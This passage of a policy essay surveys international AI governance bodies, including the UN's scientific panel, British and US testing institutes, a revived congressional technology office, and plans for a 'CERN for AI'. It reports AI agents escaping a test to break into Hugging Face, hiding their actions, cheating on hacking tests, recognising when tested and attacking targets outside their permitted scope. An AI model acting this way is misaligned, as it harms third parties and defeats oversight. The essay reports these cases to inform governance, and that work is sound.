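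The General Assembly voted to appoint all 40 experts anyway, for three years from 12 February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two Americans, a Russian, an Iranian and an Israeli among them. Two members are from China, and all 40 serve in a personal capacity. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, an investigative journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

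The resolution asks the Panel for an annual report that synthesises existing research, and for shorter thematic briefs when the members think them necessary. Their work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe what a rule would do but shouldn't tell governments to adopt it. They have no power to demand data from a company or a state.

They must also leave out military AI. This is a large gap because a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an army's. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) interprets the limit as also excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where this concerns the military.

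The Panel's funding is modest and mostly voluntary. The resolution asks the UN to support the Panel from existing resources and encourages donors to add to them. The first report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for contributions without which the Panel could not have done its work.

No government approves the Panel's text. Its findings are not subject to UN review either, according to the Panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Members affirm broad agreement with the first report but are not expected to endorse every point. This let them work fast. They first met in March 2026 and published on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online.

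### What the first assessment found

The central finding is that AI's capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Part of the reason is technical. The UN Panel reports that some models have memorised the answers to public tests, some may recognise when they are being tested, and some tests have become too easy to distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

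Companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. This supports the third premise of the case for new institutions, that existing law and voluntary promises leave a gap.

Control over the technology is also concentrated. In 2025, private firms produced 91% of notable models. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Meanwhile, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

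The Panel also lists questions on which it cannot draw confident conclusions, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how much it helps terrorists make biological weapons, and how it affects jobs. One study found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The Panel takes this difference as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That is plausible, but the studies also cover different workers, so they can't show which institutions made the difference.

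The Panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, and finds that their effectiveness is rarely measured. It does not say which new body would make AI safer, because hardly anyone has researched the question.

In places the Panel comes close to recommending policy. It writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for a permanent dialogue with developers. Because the Panel is itself a UN body, governments that already distrust the UN may doubt its impartiality on this option.

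The report came out five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year, and its co-chairs write a non-binding summary. For the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, the co-chairs must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that first promised the Panel. Governments can't edit the Panel's findings, but at that review the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel continues.

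### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs an older assessment. When Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, it commissioned him to lead a report on the risks of general-purpose AI. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

Governments have less of a role here than in the IPCC. About 30 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. But the interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) from Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, gives the chair ultimate responsibility for the text. The chair can settle a disagreement faster than a group of delegates might, though readers then have to trust the chair.

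The report also has a weaker legal basis than the UN Panel, because no treaty or resolution requires it. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat, hosted by its AI Safety Institute, until the participating countries agree on "a suitable long-term international home". The arrangement developed through practice, without a founding plan, and has worked quite well so far. When a yearly report proved too slow, the writers published two short updates, in October and November 2025.

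The 2026 edition says that by 2030 AI progress could slow, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research, and it does not forecast which will happen. It finds that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how it behaves in use. Experts still disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

They call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma, which is similar to Collingridge's: early measures may prove useless or harmful, but late ones may come after the harm. At a session on the report that month, covered in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio again acknowledged deep uncertainty. Five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he was asked at the session what had changed since 2025, and he pointed to agents that work for long periods, use credentials and the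 internet, and interact with one another, all with less human oversight.

### A model six weeks old

Suppose a company announces a model with alarming abilities but shares it with only a few partners, and six weeks later a government asks a scientific panel how dangerous the model is. If the panel followed the IPCC's normal procedure, expert review alone would take longer than the six weeks since the announcement.

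The UN Panel faced almost this situation. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability led to the June executive order, on 7 April, while the Panel was drafting. The Panel's references include two web pages that Anthropic published that day and a May article about using the model to harden Mozilla's Firefox browser. In its opening chapters, the Panel cites these sources for the general points that developers set their own danger thresholds without outside verification, that defenders will need AI too, and that freely downloadable models will become a bigger worry as they reach dangerous capabilities. These points are sensible, but a government can't use them to judge how dangerous Mythos is.

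A panel without access could go somewhat further by separating the company's claims from those that someone else had checked, and by comparing the claims with the trend. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it should grow by about 15% to 27% in six weeks. If a company claims that its new model handles tasks ten times as long as the best model could six weeks earlier, the panel could say that either something unusual has happened or the claim is wrong. It could also name the test that would settle the question, though it couldn't say which explanation was right.

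By the same arithmetic, the length of those tasks grows three- to eightfold in twelve months, so an annual report ages quickly. Updates help, and the Panel's first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, was a good test of them. It appeared on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The evaluation group METR had published an outside investigation only on 26 August. The brief's figures of around 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, as given in dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, match METR's. So the Panel needed less than four weeks once detailed evidence was public, and most of the delay came from waiting for that evidence.

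The brief also improved a debate that had been going badly, with Yann LeCun blaming the break-in on poor engineering and some AI researchers predicting human extinction. The UN Panel agreed that the immediate lesson was about poor engineering, since OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity practices. But it also warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a reason to think that AI will stay controllable.

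At an event in New York, Bengio asked people to distinguish what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. A scientific panel can make this distinction even on questions it can't settle.

Writing faster would not help a panel assess a secret model, though. A panel can ask for data, and after the brief Guterres encouraged frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with it, but a company with something to hide can ignore the request. The Panel could publish its questions and name the companies that did not answer, which would put some pressure on them and probably requires no new mandate. Having members who work for developers doesn't solve the problem either. Joëlle Barral, for instance, is an executive at Google DeepMind, but the other members can't check what she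 might know in confidence, and they would have good reason to be wary of relying on a colleague's employer.

### Pressure from states, and two panels with one chair

Governments do not approve the AI panels' texts, so their delegates cannot delete an awkward figure at the last minute, but governments can also ignore the result more easily. This matters most for the United States, which has three quarters of the computing power and objected to how the UN chose its Panel. In the two-developer game, convincing both developers of the danger did far more good than convincing one. If rival governments respond in the same way, a finding that both the United States and China accept would be much more useful than one that either dismisses.

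Line-by-line approval by state delegates would work poorly for most findings about AI, because a sentence about what the best models can do may be out of date before the delegates agree on it. It would make more sense for things that change slowly, such as a shared definition of loss of control or a standard form for reporting incidents. States could approve a few pages of that kind while the scientists published the rest on their own authority.

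The complaint about duplication is partly right. The two AI panels have the same chair, and the UN Panel cites the Safety Report for the evidence dilemma and for its conclusion about developers' goodwill. A reader therefore shouldn't count agreement between them as two independent confirmations.

The UN Panel covers a lot that a report on safety risks wouldn't. For example, it describes errors in machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A clinic there may find that warning more useful than a forecast of superintelligence, since one system translated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides".

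Poorer states also gain most from a free assessment that isn't meant to sell them anything. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. A shared report lets a small delegation arrive in Geneva knowing roughly as much as a large one. It would help more if it were available in more languages. The Panel's page for the *Preliminary Report* offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. And an Eritrean health ministry can't learn from the report whether the next version of a translation system still confuses antibiotics with insecticides, because somebody has to test that version to find out.

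## Testing institutes and technology-assessment offices

Testing whether a translation system still confuses antibiotics with insecticides requires access to the system, a well-designed test and computers to run it on. Testing institutes do this when developers cooperate. Lawmakers then need someone to explain the results and the options for responding to them. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did this kind of work for the US Congress from 1972 to 1995, and some members want to revive it to deal with AI.

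### An office that worked for Congress

Congress founded OTA because it had few technical experts of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a senator complained in 1963 that committees often relied on the scientists who would spend the money if a programme went ahead.

A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set OTA's policy. The director sat on the board without a vote, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. When all twelve members voted, neither party could issue a subpoena without at least one vote from the other.

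OTA could begin a study at the request of a committee chair or the board, or on the director's initiative after consulting the board. A chair could also forward a request from the committee's senior minority member. Taking requests tied most of OTA's work to decisions Congress faced, but an office that waits for requests can miss a danger no chair has noticed. The second director, Russell Peterson, had his staff draw up their own list of priorities, from space technology to employment. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* describes this as truer to the original idea of early warning.

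OTA's founding law barred its staff from running laboratories or test facilities. They gathered what others knew and set out the options without recommending one. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* describes a case from 1980, when Congress was considering whether to make manufacturers put chemical markers in explosives so that police could trace them after a bombing. The manufacturers called the idea costly and ineffective. OTA found that the markers could help the police but raised real problems of safety and cost. Congress did what the manufacturers wanted, but it had evidence from a source independent of them.

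OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Its annual budget grew from $2 million to $21.3 million. Congress capped its staff at 143 for its last decade, though it also used many contractors. Critics complained that a study could take 18 months or more, by which time Congress had often decided. Some Republicans also thought the office was biased, especially after it criticised President Reagan's missile-defence plan.

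In 1995 a new Republican majority that wanted a smaller government cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its main argument was duplication. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, said OTA had done a good job but other agencies could do the same work. An essay from that year, *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, notes that opponents had raised much the same concerns before OTA existed.

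The record since then counts against Packard. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that took over part of OTA's work, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. Many of OTA's 750 documents were short, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but 16 assessments in 18 years is a weak replacement. GAO has since set up a larger science office and may do better now. These figures come from the Congressional Research Service, which is not neutral, because Packard named it as another possible replacement.

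### What a revived office could do about AI

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so reviving OTA mainly requires money. On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and a Republican introduced a bill to bring it back as the Congressional Office of Technology. As described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, the bill addresses most of the old complaints. Any member could ask for technical help and get an answer within 14 days. The board would have to balance full studies between the parties as far as practicable, and the director would publish how many requests from each party the office had completed. To avoid duplication, the office would coordinate with the two agencies that were supposed to replace OTA.

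For example, a senator who hears OpenAI's proposal to publish each model's perplexity could ask the office whether the figure would show rivals who was ahead. At present she would probably have to ask a company. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how company briefings fill the gap left by Congress's lack of technical knowledge. Independent experts are hard to hire because AI companies pay far more than Congress can. The bill would let the office borrow scientists from universities and industry for up to a year, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. The safeguards would have to be strict, since a borrowed engineer may want to return to her old employer.

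The bill doesn't specify a budget. The most recent request was for $6 million, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported that 34 House Democrats had backed the same sum in May 2025. Six million dollars is less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget in 2019 dollars, and it is what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in a year, according to Transformer.

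Two cheaper options come from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make the watchdog's science office permanent, and its draft *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would give Congress a science adviser with an office. Earlier bills to revive OTA did not advance, and the current one will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members arrive in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help the bill's mostly Democratic sponsors. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

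### One model through a British evaluation

A revived office would still need someone to produce the test results. The strongest public tester is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023. The government allocated it £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff about a year later. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it can test an unreleased one only if the developer agrees.

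AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra this autumn. OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version with its safeguards against hacking switched off, which is normal when testers want to know what a model can do. AISI has other tests for whether the safeguards work.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. A US security company helped to build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its defences. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate route for an attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model began on a computer connected to the network, with no login details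 and no instructions on how to break in. It had to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

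Twelve successes in twelve independent runs are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate for the model as low as about 78%. Even that rate would be alarming, given that each attempt costs only $168.

The set-up limits what the test shows more than the number of runs does. The network had automated defences but no people watching for intruders, and the institute had turned off one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A router error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's admission that the models therefore started from "a position of assumed compromise". The test shows that the models can take over a well-defended network once they have a foothold inside it, but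 not that they can get the foothold or evade a competent security team.

Tests can also understate a model's abilities. AISI has found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, and that models cheated in all its tests of hacking ability. It describes the Zero Energy result as a minimum.

The results go to the developer, the government and the public. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has described the aim as working with developers to find and fix weaknesses before a system is in wide use, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The Prime Minister saw the findings on GPT-6.2 Astra before he gave a statement on human control of AI on 30 November. The public saw them a day later, about two weeks after OpenAI put the model on sale, according to TRT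 Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said that the version on sale had stricter safeguards and that customers had to pass an extra check for wider access.

Testing is itself risky, because a country that founds a testing institute adds another place from which a model can escape. On 28 July, the AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. The institute published an account of its mistake and later changed its security, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

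### The American institute and the network

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency. It also depends on voluntary access. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the spending package then before Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's budget is more than eight times that amount, although nearly all the companies AISI wants to test are American.

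Agencies other than CAISI also lead the government's most sensitive tests. In June, Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for assessing frontier models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Secrecy makes some sense for tests of hacking ability, because a published test can help attackers and later models may learn the answers. But outsiders can't check classified results, and smaller developers can't learn from them.

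The British and American institutes have worked together since 2024, when they tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. The institutes didn't need the developer's permission because anyone can download the model. Testers are therefore most independent when a model is already public and its release can no longer be prevented.

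Both countries were founding members of what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of safety institutes. The other founders were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, but not China. The members compare methods and run joint tests. An exercise in 2025 covered AI agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or hack. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the members continued to work on common good practice, according to AISI.

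This work is badly needed because two institutes can reach different verdicts on the same model if one gives it more time or words the task differently. Agreed methods would let Kenya, for example, rely on a test done in Singapore. However, the network can't obtain a model for its members, and it could not stop one founding member from interfering with another's access two months after Seoul.

### Early access, withdrawn and restored

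In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior official said the office asked because the companies were American, and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. The wish to protect American systems first is understandable, because if a model can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, the grid's owners would want to know about them before a foreign agency does, even a friendly one.

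The request seems to have had no legal force, but Anthropic appears to have followed it. The company did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying the model was available only to certain US organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to other leading models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. British officials also played the matter down, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

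Washington soon lifted the block, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the change to lobbying by Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. So the public learned of both the request and its reversal mainly from unnamed officials.

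Voluntary access is very useful while everyone wants it to continue. It produced the Zero Energy result, and a company that cooperates willingly may hand over more than a law would require. But a government that neither owned the model nor ran the test could interrupt the access with a request, and Britain, which had nothing to enforce, got it back by asking.

A British law could make testing a condition of sale in Britain. That would help if a developer changed its mind about testing, but not much if the US government did. The company could sell elsewhere, and the US government could use export controls to keep a model in the US, as it did with Fable 5 in June. Britain's best protection is probably to run tests that American officials and companies find useful.

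### Institutes outside government

A government institute is badly placed to study its own government. AISI's civil servants can measure how persuasive a chatbot is, but they would find it awkward to publish a study of how a prime minister might use one to stay in power. The British government described the institute's main report on AI trends as "not intended to make policy recommendations". Universities and charities can make such recommendations and can also work for years on questions that no minister has asked.

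The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study, among other things, how humanity might go extinct. Its researchers took the dangers of superintelligent AI seriously when most governments and AI researchers did not. It had several million pounds from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, so a lack of donors was not why it closed.

The institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. The faculty gave little public explanation, so it is unclear how much it objected to the research and how much to the way the institute was run. A host that controls hiring can close an institute even when donors are willing to fund it. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which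 began inside the institute, left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent charity and still operates.

A research group that leaves a university to become a charity no longer answers to a dean, but it still depends on donors. A charity with one or two large funders has to care what they think, and if they share its view of AI, perhaps nobody will challenge its weakest arguments. Charities also depend on developers for what they most need for testing, since only the developer can provide an unreleased model and the internal records of what it did.

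Commercial evaluators face this problem more directly. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real, current software with no planted flaws, which usefully complements tests on a simulated network. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular praises OpenAI's "commitment to testing and security" and the depth of evaluation it allowed. A company that hopes to be invited back has a reason to give such praise. Still, Irregular reported a sharp increase in hacking ability, which was not a flattering result for OpenAI. AISI also reported a sharp increase, and this makes Irregular's finding more credible because AISI does not need OpenAI's money.

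### Whether anyone has to act on a finding

After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet and to deal with security flaws within hours. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that the advice was not new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Organisations that had ignored it before were still free to do so. The week before, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had left millions of benefit claimants unable to use many of its online services for days.

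Studying a risk can be a form of preparation even if it obliges nobody to act. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, members of Congress turned to a report on biological weapons that OTA had published in 1993, two years before Congress closed the office. Defenders can also use test results to estimate how long they have to prepare. AISI found that recent freely downloadable models could hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, a model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities but without its safeguards might become freely downloadable between January and April 2027. AISI warns that the gap may not hold for the latest jumps in ability, but a hospital could still use these dates as a rough guide for planning its defenses.

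Developers also fix some problems voluntarily. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, although they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Companies have their own reasons to want better safeguards, but less reason to delay a profitable release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch and reported weeks after the launch that, in simulations, the model had attacked software outside its permitted targets more often than its predecessors. The arrangement did not require OpenAI to wait for that report, or anyone in government to decide whether the launch should go ahead.

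Lau and colleagues report that a draft US bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would go further by requiring the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules. A full year of maximum fines would total $365 million, less than half a percent of what investors put into Anthropic in November. In the two-developer game, a penalty that small relative to the prize would not change the outcome.

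There is also a case against making findings binding. If a bad result automatically blocked a release, developers who now volunteer their models would have a strong reason to stop. Testers would also need to be right more often, since a developer told to shelve a model because of Zero Energy could reasonably object that the router was faulty. OTA could help both sides of an argument partly because its reports left the decision to them.

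Air safety offers a compromise. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't order changes. However, the law requires the Transportation Department to reply to the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days, and to give reasons if it refuses. A similar rule for AI could give the developer and the responsible minister a month to say publicly what they will do about a serious finding. This would add little burden, and they could still refuse, but they would have to explain why. The rule would not help with a model that the institute never received, as happened with Mythos 5.1 in September.

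## Shared research laboratories and the idea of a CERN for AI

A laboratory funded by several states could train its own AI models and examine how they work whenever its researchers liked, whereas a testing institute can study only the models that developers hand over. This is one reason why scientists, politicians and even heads of AI companies keep calling for a "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Some want a place to work out how to make AI safe, while others want Europe to catch up with the United States and China. A laboratory that did well at helping Europe catch up could make AI safety harder to achieve.

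### What CERN's founders agreed

The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European research laboratory in December 1949. Many of Europe's best physicists had left for America, and no European country could easily afford accelerators as large as the American ones. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) adds that CERN's founders hoped to bring a divided continent together. Twelve states signed its founding convention in 1953, and the convention took effect in September 1954.

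The convention contains four rules that any imitator has to copy or replace:

- Each member state has one vote in the governing council. Germany pays about a fifth of the members' contributions and has the same vote as Estonia.
- Members pay according to their national income.
- CERN must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.
- CERN has "no concern with work for military requirements".

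Members also had to stay for at least seven years, which reduced the risk that funding would stop before an accelerator was finished.

CERN's money went into machines that are hard to divide among countries, since part of an accelerator can't find new particles. Governments therefore had a good reason to put everything in one place, even if that place was in another country. The council sets the budget and decides which machines to build, while large teams from universities run most of the experiments. Two of these teams searched for the Higgs boson with detectors of different designs, and both announced in July 2012 that they had found a new particle. Building two detectors was expensive, but it let physicists check each team's result against the other's.

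CERN also produced unplanned inventions, most famously the World Wide Web, which began in 1989 as a way for physicists to share information. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, CERN inspired the design of later organisations in molecular biology and astronomy. This suggests that the model can be adapted to other sciences, at least those whose results don't need to be kept secret.

### One name for several laboratories

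RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts of a "CERN for AI" and finds no consistent view of what form such a body should take or what it should be for. It proposes comparing them using Michael Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool for assessing how attractive a market is. The five forces are rivalry among existing firms, the threat of new ones, the threat of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and customers.

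The tool is helpful for a laboratory that wants to train frontier models, which would have to buy chips from a few powerful suppliers and compete with richer rivals for staff. Its customers could also download a decent substitute for its models for free. But the tool fits a safety laboratory rather badly, because such a laboratory should welcome rivals copying its best ideas, which a business tries to prevent.

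*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) offers a simpler division by purpose. States could pool computing power to develop frontier models, to produce public goods with AI, or to do safety research. Most well-known advocates lean towards one of these purposes.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, leans towards merging existing frontier efforts into a single project that would be highly secure, safe and transparent. The project would take over frontier AI development, which needs a different kind of institution from a research laboratory.

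The computer scientists Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens helped found CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, in 2018. They want a central facility with enough computing power to attract talented people, where public researchers could work together. Their argument is closest to the one for the original CERN, and most of the benefits they hope for would be public goods.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested in 2025 that countries collaborate, as they do at CERN, on the last steps towards human-level AI to make them as safe as possible. He also wanted an inspectorate to watch for dangerous projects elsewhere. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, focuses more narrowly on research into AI's risks and concludes that an international body would do this research better than a national or local one.

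These purposes have different requirements, and a government that promises a "CERN for AI" has not yet decided which of them it is funding. Studying why models deceive their users requires access to models that do so, but not necessarily the largest computer in the world. Training a frontier model does require that computer, and probably a good deal of secrecy.

### A €35 billion design

The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had called for a research body that would pool Europe's resources as CERN had. The think tank took up her call in 2024 with *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues. *CERN for AI* argued that competitive general-purpose models had become too expensive for any single European government or company, and estimated that the new institution would cost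 €30–35 billion over three years. Petropoulos and colleagues then worked out how the institution would run.

Its mission would be to pioneer "the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and to speed up useful applications. At least a quarter of its spending on staff and computing would have to go to foundational research, such as working out what happens inside a model or building models with mathematically guaranteed limits. This minimum is meant to keep projects that promise quick results from using up the money. Up to three quarters could still go to larger models, applications and hardware, so the laboratory would be only partly devoted to safety.

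For managing research, they borrow from ARPA, the American defence agency (now DARPA) that created the forerunner of the internet. ARPA finds unusually able people, gives each an ambitious problem and a budget, and lets them hire universities or companies to work on it. In the European version, a programme would go through these stages:

1. A prospective programme director spends three months refining the plan with a panel of independent experts.
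2. The panel recommends whether to go ahead, and the laboratory's leaders decide.
3. The leaders put the programme in a lower or an upper security tier.
4. It runs for five to seven years, with outside reviews at agreed points.
5. The laboratory publishes the results, licenses them or helps to found a company around them.

Petropoulos and colleagues would accept a success rate of only about one programme in ten if the successes were large enough. That is reasonable for research, though finance ministers may need persuading.

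The security tiers are the biggest change from CERN. Lower-tier work would mostly be done at partner institutions across Europe, which also helps politically because more countries get some of the money. Upper-tier work, such as research on hacking, would almost always stay in-house and involve very few outsiders. Access to the laboratory's finished models would also depend on how dangerous they are. At first, anyone could download them. If models became too dangerous for that, the laboratory would license the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to vetted companies. For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and let customers use the model only through its own servers.

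A board of political representatives, one from each member country, would control the laboratory, with votes weighted partly by how much each country had invested. The board would appoint the director and approve major decisions on scaling up and releasing models, but would stay out of daily work. Two boards of independent experts would advise it, one auditing whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other whether it was following its safety rules. A governance plan would specify in advance which capabilities should trigger stricter checks. This is sensible because nobody can write good permanent rules for models that don't exist yet.

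The expert boards could only advise on releases, though, and nobody outside would formally oversee the political board. The proposal relies on its members to serve the citizens of all participating countries. That may be enough for a research institute, but it's rather weak protection if the laboratory builds something that a government wants for itself.

Founding an organisation by treaty takes years, so the Centre instead prefers a "joint undertaking", a type of public-private body that EU law already provides for. Europe's joint undertaking for supercomputers, EuroHPC, was running ten months after the Commission proposed it. But it had only 36 staff by the end of 2023, partly because it had trouble finding specialists. It had also chosen restrictive hiring rules that the law did not require.

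Funding is the weakest part of the plan. The budget is €10–12 billion a year for three years, some eight or nine times what CERN's members pay annually, and about €25 billion of the total would go on data centres. But the programmes last five to seven years, and the chips wear out or become obsolete after about four. The plan acknowledges this gap and calls for long-term commitments like CERN's, but it doesn't identify a source for them. Licence fees and renting out spare computers might help, although relying on licence fees would give the laboratory a reason to release models sooner.

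### What seven governments launched

On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg started a much smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), at a summit in Paris. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as a way to combine public computing capacity with private investment. EFAI appears to have grown out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission had meant to launch in the first quarter of the year. Like EFAI, the earlier project planned a non-profit laboratory, and MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists similar research priorities for it.

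Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* gives the fullest account of the terms. The states are setting up a public consortium to hold their shared computing time. The consortium will be the shareholder of a non-profit company, the laboratory, which will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose the leadership and the first research topics. Separating the two bodies is a good idea because it lets governments keep the public assets without having to decide which experiments use them.

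The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million of this over five years, in money, computing time and help from engineers. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes the private pledge to the American chipmaker AMD and to Schwarz Digits, which belongs to the German group that owns Lidl. Nobody has published how much cash the laboratory will get. The states are also studying whether to provide 100 million hours of computing a year for five years on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models.

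| | CERN | The Centre's plan | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Particle physics | Trustworthy AI and a stronger European economy | New kinds of AI research and less dependence on foreign providers |
| Members | 12 states at its founding | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Seven EU states, with room for more |
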